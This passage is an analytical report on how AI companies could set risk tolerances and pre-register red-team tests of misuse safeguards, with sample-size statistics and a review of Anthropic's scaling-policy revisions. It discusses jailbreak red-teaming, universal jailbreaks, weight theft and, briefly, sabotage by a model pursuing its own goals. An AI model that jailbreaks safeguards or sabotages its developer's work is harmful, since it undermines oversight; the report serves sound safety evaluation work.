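Estimates of this kind vary widely. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 forecasters and experts. The middle half of their answers for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent. If those were estimates of unprotected risk, a tolerance of 0.1 percent would require safeguards that are 90 percent effective at the top of the range and none at the bottom.

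The invented example shows what a tenfold error does. The tolerance is 0.001 throughout.

| True unprotected risk per year | Effectiveness actually needed | Residual risk with 95% effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.0001 |
| 0.02 | 95% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 99.5% | 0.01 |

Raising the required effectiveness from 95 to 99.5 percent means the safeguards can let through only a tenth as much harm. Anterola and colleagues face the same problem, because the estimate of global cybercrime losses behind their total has a tenfold range. Across that range, the required effectiveness runs from about 93 to 99.3 percent. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total risk where rare, very large disasters account for much of the harm, and they recommend modelling such disasters separately.

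These errors are a serious reason not to treat 95 percent as a precise requirement, but a weaker reason to skip the calculation. A company that skips it still accepts some level of risk, and outsiders can't see which estimate was wrong. If the company makes its estimates before testing, there is also no reason to expect errors in them to move the requirement towards the safeguards' score, whereas a company that sets the pass mark after testing may choose one to match that score.

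Experiments can narrow the range. The same forecasters predicted that 27 percent of novices with access to AI would complete three core laboratory tasks in a 2025 trial. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those with just the internet. After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, the forecasters agreed much more closely about outbreak risk. They also said that their median estimate of that risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent if a repeat trial found that 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. A company could use an estimate like this to link a risk indicator to an amount of risk before it has the trial result.

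### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Frameworks mostly avoid such estimates by relying on capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a risk threshold might be that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a deadly attack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

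Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds because harm depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself, as well as on capability. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may therefore unintentionally permit very different amounts of risk. A risk threshold can use one unit for both, such as expected deaths, and leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards. They also argue that once companies have estimated a risk, they have strong incentives to call it acceptable, and that setting a limit in advance can prevent this.

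Koessler and colleagues accept, however, that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, partly because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack, so that no single person can control the overall estimate.

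Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and the matching safeguards, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Until risk estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimate suggests is too lax, if it has good reasons to distrust the estimate or the capability brings large benefits. Campos and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a company must stop development if it doesn't reach the required control level.

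The two positions differ on how reliable an estimate must be before it can bind a company. Koessler and colleagues are right that an unreliable estimate shouldn't decide a release by itself. But if the company may disregard the estimate after seeing how its safeguards performed, it regains the freedom that the limit was meant to remove. It could avoid this by debating the estimate and its uncertainties early, then using the estimate to set a binding pass mark. Later doubts about the estimate would be a reason to revise the pass mark openly, showing the old and new figures side by side.

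### Choosing the tolerance

Campos and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated its risk tolerance in this form. At the end of that year, Stelling and colleagues judged that xAI had implicitly set a tolerance for misuse but had not set one for loss of control. Companies still accept some risk with every release. If someone has estimated the risk without safeguards and how effective the safeguards are, the backwards calculation can give a rough figure for the risk a company accepts.

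Campos and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the tolerance, since the public bears the harm, and Koessler and colleagues agree. Copying a figure from another industry still leaves a wide choice. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. For a member of the public's yearly risk of death, UK nuclear regulators treat anything above one in 10,000 as unacceptable and anything below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A company that can't defend a single number could adopt a similar pair of limits and commit to reducing any risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable.

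The tolerance also needs to specify which risks it covers. US regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If the company in the invented example means its 0.001 to cover four kinds of misuse, each with an unprotected risk of 0.02, an equal split allows 0.00025 for each. The required effectiveness for each then rises from 95 to 98.75 percent.

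### Attackers who adapt

The simple formula treats effectiveness as fixed, but a new jailbreak can lower it, and easier attacks may attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues say their models leave out the extra attackers. If a jailbreak doubled both the chance of success and the number of attempts, the harm would quadruple. Safeguards that were 95 percent effective at release would then be 80 percent effective, measured against the original estimate of unprotected risk.

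A company can set its pass mark above the calculated minimum and keep testing after release. In Clymer and colleagues' procedure, red-teamers keep searching for weaknesses and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might. The developer feeds the results into the risk model. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed the tolerance, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. When they simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to exceed the tolerance because attackers needed time to carry out their plans. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, and Clymer and colleagues say that one month would be too slow for any harm an attacker could cause within days.

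## Writing and registering a safeguard test in advance

A company that bases its pass mark on its risk tolerance can still meet that mark by choosing an easy test. To rule this out, it has to write down the whole test and file a dated copy before anyone has results, as clinical researchers do when they register a trial.

The company can't fill in every field at once, because an early criterion has to predate the capability finding, when the model and its filters may not exist yet. One solution is to register twice. The company first fixes the threat, the attacker, the pass mark and the consequences of failure. Once it has a finished system, but before testing it, it adds the version and the tasks without changing the earlier entries. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how evaluators should report their work, allows for both registrations. It asks evaluators to register methods and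 decision rules shortly before a run and to explain how these relate to any registration made at the design stage.

### The fields of a registered test

The table continues the example of the novice and the pathogen, with invented figures.

| Field | Example entry | When to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Someone with undergraduate biology uses the public service to make a known pathogen | Early |
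| Attacker's skill and resources | One person with $30,000, six months and access to other AI models | Early |
| System version | The weights, filters and settings intended for release, identified by their hashes (short digital fingerprints) | Before testing |
| Red-teaming effort | 3,000 independent attempts, on tasks drawn at random from a fixed set | Early; task set before testing |
| Successful attack | Outside biologists judge the answer at least half as useful as the unprotected model's | Early |
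| Pass mark | Success rate below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence | Early |
| Stopping rule | Testers complete all 3,000 attempts, and nobody sees the scores until the end | Early |
| Analysis | Exact upper bound on the success rate; an attempt with a missing log counts as a success | Early |
| Who runs it | An outside firm whose testers earn a bonus for each success and own no shares in the company | Early; firm named before testing |
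| Dated record | Full text with a government institute, hash in a public log | Early |
| After a failure | No release; repairs, then a fresh test, up to a stated number of times | Early |

A company could weaken most of these entries without changing the pass mark. It could, for instance, hire testers who know less about the safeguards than the public will soon after release. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by giving red-teamers at least as much information about the safeguards as an attacker would have. They also give red-teamers everything that a novice, defined as someone with less than $30,000, could get, including other AI models.

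Registering a single system version is awkward because good safeguards keep changing. In the same example, the developer retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks. Such a company can register the starting version and the updating routine. Clymer and colleagues also bar the developer from training on the red team's attempts outside that routine, since the safeguards might otherwise become good at stopping only those testers.

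Outsiders would also want to know that the system the company released is the one it tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secure hardware that could hash a model's weights and code during the evaluation and again during deployment, then compare the hashes. The paper estimates that this is one to four years from being feasible.

The company should test the unprotected model as well. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that both results are useful but each is limited on its own. If attackers get nothing useful from the protected system, the safeguards may have stopped them, or the model may not have known the answers. The unprotected model's answers also provide a standard for grading. Clymer and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's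 answer. A company that wants to count successes therefore has to say in advance which score qualifies.

The rules for submitting answers affect the result. Clymer and colleagues let red-teamers submit an answer for scoring every five minutes without penalty. Penalising wrong answers would make the same safeguards look stronger. It would also be more realistic, because a real attacker who follows bad instructions loses time.

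Employees and shareholders who run the test have a reason not to try very hard to break the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer hires contractors on a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It also pays members of the public for successful attacks through a bounty programme.

### How many clean attempts a pass mark needs

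If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. To hold the chance of wrongly passing safeguards with a true success rate of 0.1 percent to 5 percent, the company needs

0.999^n ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 2,995. A quick approximation is the rule of three: after n attempts with no successes, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to eight public test sets. The largest has 2,100 prompts. A widely used set of 520 would come back clean 59 percent of the time from a system with a true rate of 0.1 percent.

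A test that allows no successes is hard on good safeguards too. If the true rate is 0.05 percent, half of what the company allows, they will still fail more than three times in four. A longer test can allow a few successes and keep the same 5 percent chance of a false pass:

| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.05% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.01% |
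|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

The purpose of the stopping rule is to make the company choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 attempts, sees one success, and continues to 4,740 in the hope of passing on the next row down. This gives it two chances to pass, so if the true success rate is 0.1 percent, the probability of a false pass rises from 5 to 7.6 percent.

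Retests after a failure cause the same problem. If the repairs achieve nothing and the company tests five times, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 percent. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a rule for audits of AI systems that do research, which would help here too. Every audit that starts uses up part of an error budget set beforehand, even if nobody finishes it. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5 percent over five tests, a company could allow 1 percent for each, which would require 4,603 clean attempts per test.

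The 95 percent confidence level is itself a choice, and Kaur derives an alternative from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers true rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent equally likely. A clean result then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100, which takes 9,204 attempts. Stricter pass marks require more attempts. At 95 percent confidence, a pass mark of 0.01 percent requires about 30,000 clean attempts, and one of 0.001 percent requires about 300,000. Kaur sets 100,000 attempts as a rough limit on what is feasible and recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence beyond it.

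All these figures depend on the attempts being independent, and red-team attempts seldom are. Testers often write a few basic prompts and produce many variations on each, and a filter that stops one variation will probably stop the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 attempts give about as much information as 880 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 0.1 percent to about 0.34 percent. Kaur treats the correction as a rule of thumb and recommends modeling the clustering for the final figure.

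The registered analysis must also define the unit it counts, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic reported four harmful results among 328 prompts for Claude 2, from which Kaur calculates a 95 percent range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public reports from developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

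The bound covers only attacks like those in the sample, so enlarging a badly chosen sample doesn't fix it. Kaur shows that a clean result places no limit on real-world harm without some assumption linking the sample to real use. Kaur knows of no large public collection of genuine attack traffic for checking that assumption, so testers should state in the registration how they obtain their attempts and why those attempts resemble what attackers would do.

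### Experts who learn as they go

Skilled red-teamers deliberately study each refusal to choose their next attempt, so their attempts are not independent, and the hundredth may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts by one expert as one trial. A second trial needs a different expert, or the same procedure restarted with nothing carried over.

Counting each expert as one trial greatly reduces the sample size. Twenty experts who each spend 40 hours and find nothing may have made tens of thousands of attempts, but they have completed only 20 trials. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance that a similar expert would succeed in 40 hours is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14 percent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 experts, all finding nothing.

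An effort-based criterion instead sets a minimum amount of expert work per successful attack. Suppose experts succeed on average once every M hours, at a steady rate. The chance of no success in H hours is e^(−H/M), which falls to 5 percent when H is about three times M. So 3,000 hours without a success would support a claim that a success takes at least 1,000 hours on average.

The company can derive the required hours from its risk tolerance. In the earlier example, an attack took 100 hours with the unprotected model, and 20 percent of would-be attackers would spend that long. To prevent 95 percent of attacks, the safeguards have to add enough work that only 1 percent of would-be attackers would persist. If experts estimate that 1 percent would spend 600 hours, the safeguards have to add 500 hours.

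Hours are a better measure of a determined attacker than a success rate per attempt, but they bring difficulties of their own:

- **The rate isn't steady.** A hundred people working 30 hours each and ten people working 300 hours each both supply 3,000 hours. If a break needs 200 hours of groundwork, only the ten can find it, so the registration should fix the hours per person.
- **An average hides quick successes.** Even at a steady rate averaging one success in 500 hours, about a tenth of attackers would succeed within 50. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by feeding each red-teamer's whole record over time into their risk model, not just an average.
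- **The next attacker may not have to repeat the work.** A jailbreak that took an expert 1,000 hours to find takes a novice a minute to copy. An effort criterion therefore needs a separate rule for universal jailbreaks, which unlock answers to almost any dangerous question.

Hours of testing without a successful attack are also weak evidence if the same team would have failed against weak safeguards. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For a safeguard test, the company could give the team a version with deliberately weakened safeguards, without telling the team which version it was testing. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a red-team campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time when the risk is high and 10 percent when it is acceptable. The campaign is informative because it is nine times as likely to fail when the risk is acceptable.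 If the figures are 90 and 85 percent, it is only one and a half times as likely to fail.

### The closest existing proposals

The middle steps of the AI Security Institute's five-step procedure are fairly specific. Developers list three kinds of safeguards: those that keep people with access to the system from getting dangerous outputs, those that keep attackers from gaining access, and those that keep the first two kinds working over time. Developers should have outsiders either gather or assess the evidence. The institute also sees value in showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing it with redactions. An accompanying template turns the principles into a list of questions.

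Before a dangerous capability is found, a developer could decide how much evidence is enough, but the procedure leaves that judgement to the last step. The AI Security Institute later took up this question in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asking which measures of safeguards developers should use and what thresholds on them would correspond to a given level of risk. As one answer, it offers the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom worked at the institute.

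That safety case comes much closer to a registered test. It specifies the attacker, the red team's pay and access, the grading and the analysis, and it forbids deployment if the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, T. But it doesn't give a number for T, because it is meant to work for different threats and measures of harm. T also isn't necessarily set early. The hypothetical developer has already confirmed that its model is dangerous when it begins the safety case by turning a qualitative risk level, perhaps from its framework, into a number. A company that followed the method exactly could choose T at that point, when the model is finished and the company has a release date in mind.

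Much of the remaining evidence is expert judgement about whether the dangerous requests are representative, how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist. The safety case cites "expert assessment" for these claims but doesn't specify how many experts are consulted, who picks them or what happens when they disagree. To register the test, a company would need to settle these points too, because a small change in the estimate of how long attackers persist can move the result across T.

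METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers could adapt. It matches each level of risk to the safeguards a developer must have before building or releasing a model. For chemical and biological weapons, one condition of release is verifying that "thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot discover a universal jailbreak". This criterion is effort-based, and a company that adopted it early would have committed itself to a test that its safeguards could clearly fail.

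The template still leaves a good deal open. If jailbreaks occur at a steady rate, 2,000 hours of red-teaming without a success would support a claim of about 670 hours per success, and 9,000 hours would support a claim of 3,000. The condition doesn't specify who the red-teamers are or how long each works, and it doesn't count a jailbreak that unlocks only some of the dangerous answers. For cyberattacks, the template requires identity checks, monitoring for criminal use and protection of the weights, but only "best-effort" refusal training and filtering. The overall decision to accept a risk rests on "appropriate safety margins". The template is stricter about failure, barring the developer from proceeding until it has added safeguards and repeated the risk assessment.

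METR warns in the August 2025 draft of its template that the listed measures may not be enough for their level of risk. In the November revision, it adds that it doesn't believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels. The template mainly shows companies how to meet European and Californian requirements.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that frameworks commit developers to producing safety cases at set milestones. This would fix when a developer has to make its argument but leave the contents flexible, since Pistillo also wants developers to keep adjusting the framework in light of the safety cases. That is sensible for learning, but a company that revises its standard after each safety case needs another rule to prevent it from changing the standard to fit the results.

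### Proposals that say "pre-register"

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 use the term "pre-registration", and those that do are mostly about AI evaluations in general. Kaur's proposal is the closest to safeguard testing. Under it, developers would pre-register the categories of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before deciding whether to deploy. Kaur's reporting template also has entries for the evidence threshold and the cost estimates behind it. It sets no pass marks and leaves developers or regulators to judge the costs.

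*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for any AI evaluation. Evaluators define success, choose and justify their methods, specify the analysis, and submit the plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting the full data. At the end they explain every departure from the plan. The team, two of whom work at the European Commission's AI Office, argues that commercial developers have a strong incentive to report only flattering tests, and that the largest developers explain little in their model reports about why they chose their tests. The registered plan is "not carved in stone", however, and evaluators may return to earlier phases. That is reasonable for research, but a release decision would also need a rule on which changes to the plan invalidate a pass.

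*Evaluation Cards* asks for thresholds, decision rules and a list of permitted deviations, but hardly anyone seems to supply them. Manifund's *PRML*, a crowdfunding appeal for a registration tool of the same name, reports that *Evaluation Cards* looked for pre-registrations across 635 benchmarks and found none. The tool's founder also read 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could recover the decision rule in three of them, and only one gave an explicit number. The founder has an interest in showing a gap, but also reports a fair objection from one assurance firm, which said that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If that is common, criteria are being set early but kept private, so outsiders can't check them.

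Researchers have also used the method on AI systems at a small scale. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that registered the conditions under which it would let a fault detector act on a live system instead of only logging its detections. Like a company considering a release, the team was deciding whether to deploy something, and nobody else reviewed its work. The paper reports three occasions when the registered rules overrode the more convenient reading of the results.

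The first draft of a test plan can leave choices open that researchers could make after seeing the data. A review of the plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, found five such choices, including the smallest sample from which the researchers would calculate one of the rates. They settled all five in a second version before running any of the models reserved for the final test. They also named a replacement model in advance and ruled that any repair to the testing software after a reserved model had run would disqualify that model. Safeguard testers could adopt the same rule, so that a company that fixes its grading software partway through a test has to start again with fresh attackers.

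### Keeping part of the record secret

Publishing a full test could help attackers. The task set might point to the hardest steps in making a weapon, and the list of planned attacks would show which attacks the company won't try. The company's own engineers could also tune the filters to the test's tasks.

A company can publish much of the registration without that risk: the pass mark, the number of attempts or hours, the stopping rule, the name of the person who decides and the consequences of failure. It can file the rest with an outside body. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the AI Security Institute already keeps its test methods confidential to prevent manipulation. A body that holds the full text can object at the start if the test is too easy and confirm later that nothing changed, though the public has to trust its word on both.

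A cryptographic commitment requires less trust. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) states that a commitment must reveal nothing about its content and that nobody must be able to open it later to show different content. In practice, the company runs the document through a hash function and publishes the short string it produces. Changing a single digit of the pass mark would produce a completely different string. When the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published string.

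A plain hash can give away the contents of a short document. If the only secret is a pass mark, an outsider can hash every plausible value until one matches, so the company should add a long random string to the text before hashing it and reveal the string at the end. An outside party should also confirm the date of the hash. The PRML tool, whose founder is seeking money through Manifund, hashes a file of nine fields, including the threshold, and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of AI agents that modify themselves, hashed its predictions and analysis code before each round of experiments and checked the hashes again at the end.

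A hash shows that a document existed by a certain date, but not that the test was demanding, that the company reported the results honestly, or that there was only one document. A company could publish hashes of ten different criteria and later reveal only the one its safeguards met. A registry can prevent this by giving each capability threshold a single numbered entry and requiring the company to reveal every entry it makes, including replacements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a similar public log for funding agencies. The agency would sign a record with hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric and prompts, so it couldn't quietly change the rules after the applications came in.

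To keep the tasks from the engineers, someone else has to write them. Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain test sets under controlled access. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a planned sealed mode in which the testing software can check a system's outputs against expected answers that the development team can't read. In a safeguard test, an outside body could draw up the dangerous tasks, publish a hash of them when the company registers its pass mark, and hand them to the red team on the first day of testing.

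## Standards revised as models approached them: Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic has the longest public record of writing and revising safeguard standards. It has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, each with an effective date, and it keeps a changelog. Outsiders can therefore check when the company wrote or changed a requirement, and which model the requirement was about to apply to.

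The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2, the baseline, includes security meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-4 was to cover more dangerous models.

### A promise to stay one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-3 and left ASL-4 for later. It promised to define the ASL-4 evaluations, including tests to detect a model approaching that level, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. That way, it would always write the next level's tests before it had a model that could trigger them. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes this only as a commitment to define evaluations, which measure how dangerous a model is. On that description, the company didn't have to say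 in advance how well ASL-4 safeguards must work.

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and removed much of the original detail. The 2023 policy had specified the evaluations to run, the computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger threshold. Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, that fixed tests could miss new risks, and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be.

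Anthropic also replaced its list of controls for ASL-3 with a description of what the controls should achieve, which corrected the main weakness of a list. On the same day, it published a non-binding outline of the safeguards it was building: access controls, filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of the model's answers, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. But seven months before it needed ASL-3, the company had not set a figure for judging whether these safeguards achieved their goal.

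Anthropic also reported four lapses from its first year under the policy. It judged that they posed minimal risk, but the new version relaxed two of the requirements the company had missed. One set of evaluations had finished three days late, and the new version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had produced rushed tests, which is a sensible reason for the change. Tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and the new version dropped the buffer.

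### Claude Opus 4 and the unwritten level

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added two thresholds above the ones that triggered ASL-3. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it dramatically sped up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as about a thousandfold increase in effective training compute in a year. In the same changelog entry, Anthropic said it would no longer keep its promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It argued that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, so it would instead reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

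Fifty-two days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make weapons, but it did rule out the need for ASL-4.

| | What Anthropic had promised | What its policy contained when it released Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability levels | To define them for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Descriptions of CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5, added in March 2025 |
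| Warning-sign tests | To define these by the same point | No fixed tests for ASL-4, only a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| Safeguards | To describe them before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | One line on protecting weights from state-level thieves, with details of ASL-4 left to "a future update" |

Whether Anthropic broke its commitment depends on which version of the policy applies. The 2023 version required it to define the ASL-4 tests before training Opus 4, but the March 2025 version removed that requirement. Opus 4 was released in late May, so its training probably began before the end of March, and the original deadline had probably passed by the time Anthropic recorded the change.

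The promise about safeguards was still in force, but Anthropic did not yet have to fulfil it because it judged that Opus 4 fell short of the higher thresholds. If the tests had shown that the model reached them, the company would have faced the awkward task of writing the ASL-4 standard when the model was already finished and ready for release.

### ASL-3 as an acceptance criterion

For ASL-3, Anthropic did have a written standard before the capability finding. Measured against the seven parts of a full acceptance criterion, its rules on misuse look like this:

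| Part | ASL-3 Deployment Standard, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Harm to be prevented | Catastrophic misuse of the capability that triggered ASL-3 |
| Measure | Whether attackers can "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause such harm, compared with other tools |
| Pass mark | "Highly unlikely" |
| Test procedure | Red-teaming that reflects attackers' realistic access and resources |
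| Evidence required | A Safeguards Report arguing that the company has met the standard |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board |
| What happens on failure | No release or further scaling without equivalent interim measures; as a last resort, withdrawing the model or deleting its weights |

The failure clause is the strongest part, and stronger than what most companies offer, although Anthropic says it should rarely need the harshest steps. The pass mark is the weakest part because, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote, the red-teaming requirement doesn't specify hours, level of access or pass-fail criteria. Anthropic says a principled threshold would depend on other safeguards, such as how well it monitors use and how quickly it can respond to a jailbreak.

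This is a fair reason not to set a pass mark for red-teaming alone, because a company that closes a jailbreak within an hour can tolerate more jailbreaks than one that takes a month. But a company could still set a pass mark for the whole system, as Clymer and colleagues do with their single estimate of risk. Anthropic left the trade-off between these defences to the people who would write and approve the Safeguards Report.

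The standard includes one instruction that resembles pre-registration. Anthropic must "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system is operating within the accepted range of risk. The policy doesn't define that range or specify whether Anthropic must publish the evidence it chose.

ASL-3 also required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, though it excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Anthropic expected to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees on security and related work. An auditor could check that figure, but it measures effort, and a large security team can still miss vulnerabilities. The standard also called for plans for independent audits and for attacks by expert testers, but Anthropic again did not define what result would count as failure.

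The list of attackers was more exact. It covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but not state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic. A reviewer who found that a given kind of attacker could easily steal the weights would know whether that breached the standard. Anthropic changed this list, the part of the security standard least open to argument, shortly before the release.

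### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 came out. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, defining a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Employees remained on the list of attackers, but the standard now covered only those who neither had persistent access nor could request temporary access.

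For example, the earlier wording required Anthropic to be highly protected against an engineer who works on those systems every day and wants to sell the weights to a criminal gang. The later wording removed that requirement.

Anthropic called the change a minor revision to a footnote. In the changelog it argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 required protection against such people. It said the danger from novices arises when many users get an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that relatively few employees could steal the weights. The danger from a model that can do an entry-level AI researcher's job, it said, comes mostly from sabotage by the model inside the company.

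Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected in an online post that Anthropic had weakened the requirement about a week before announcing that it met it. He suspected that the new exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. He also pointed out that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to its insiders may also be vulnerable to criminal groups, which the requirement still covered.

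Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks also has a gap. If one thief posts the weights online, everyone gets a model without safeguards, which is the danger the company describes. Even if theft is much less likely than a jailbreak, the harm could last much longer, because Anthropic can't recall stolen weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic cited no new attack, incident or experiment in the changelog. It could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it last clarified which attackers were in scope. The timing suggests that somebody compared the company's actual security with the wording as the release approached and found a mismatch. Perhaps the old wording was stricter than its drafters intended, or perhaps the company couldn't meet a requirement it had intended. To begin to tell which, an outsider would need an assessment of the company's security under both wordings.

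The change may have mattered little for Opus 4, since Anthropic's point that few employees could take the weights is plausible. It matters more as a precedent. Anthropic narrowed a precise requirement in the last days before having to meet it, and its policy required only a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board's approval, and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that advises on the policy.

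### Version 3.0

By early 2026, the threshold for AI research had become hard to apply. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. When it launched the previous Opus model, it had specified which future models would need such a report, so this is a small example of an early commitment that worked.

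Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, mainly because of a collective action problem. The earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful rivals went ahead, those rivals would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

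The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the recommendations on its own. For models that could help novices make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, it plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The policy thus sets the minimum for adequate protection at what Anthropic had already built.

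That minimum has some value because Anthropic fixed it before building its next models, so a replacement filter that performed worse would not meet it. But the policy doesn't specify which attacks the company would use to compare the two filters. The minimum also doesn't rise as models get more capable, so the residual risk can grow.

The change is clearest at the next level, ASL-4, which never became a standard Anthropic had to meet. In 2025, Anthropic expected that a model able to substantially help a state weapons programme would need ASL-4 protection against both misuse and theft. The nearest threshold in the 2026 policy covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of topics, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats early.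 The tougher standard, under which even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, appears only among the recommendations to industry.

Under the recommendations, developers should provide "a strong argument" that a model won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a threshold has been passed or which safeguards would be enough, and that lists of required controls proved too rigid. It acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

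The 2023 commitment to pause whenever safeguards fell behind has narrowed too. The company now promises to delay only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
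- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

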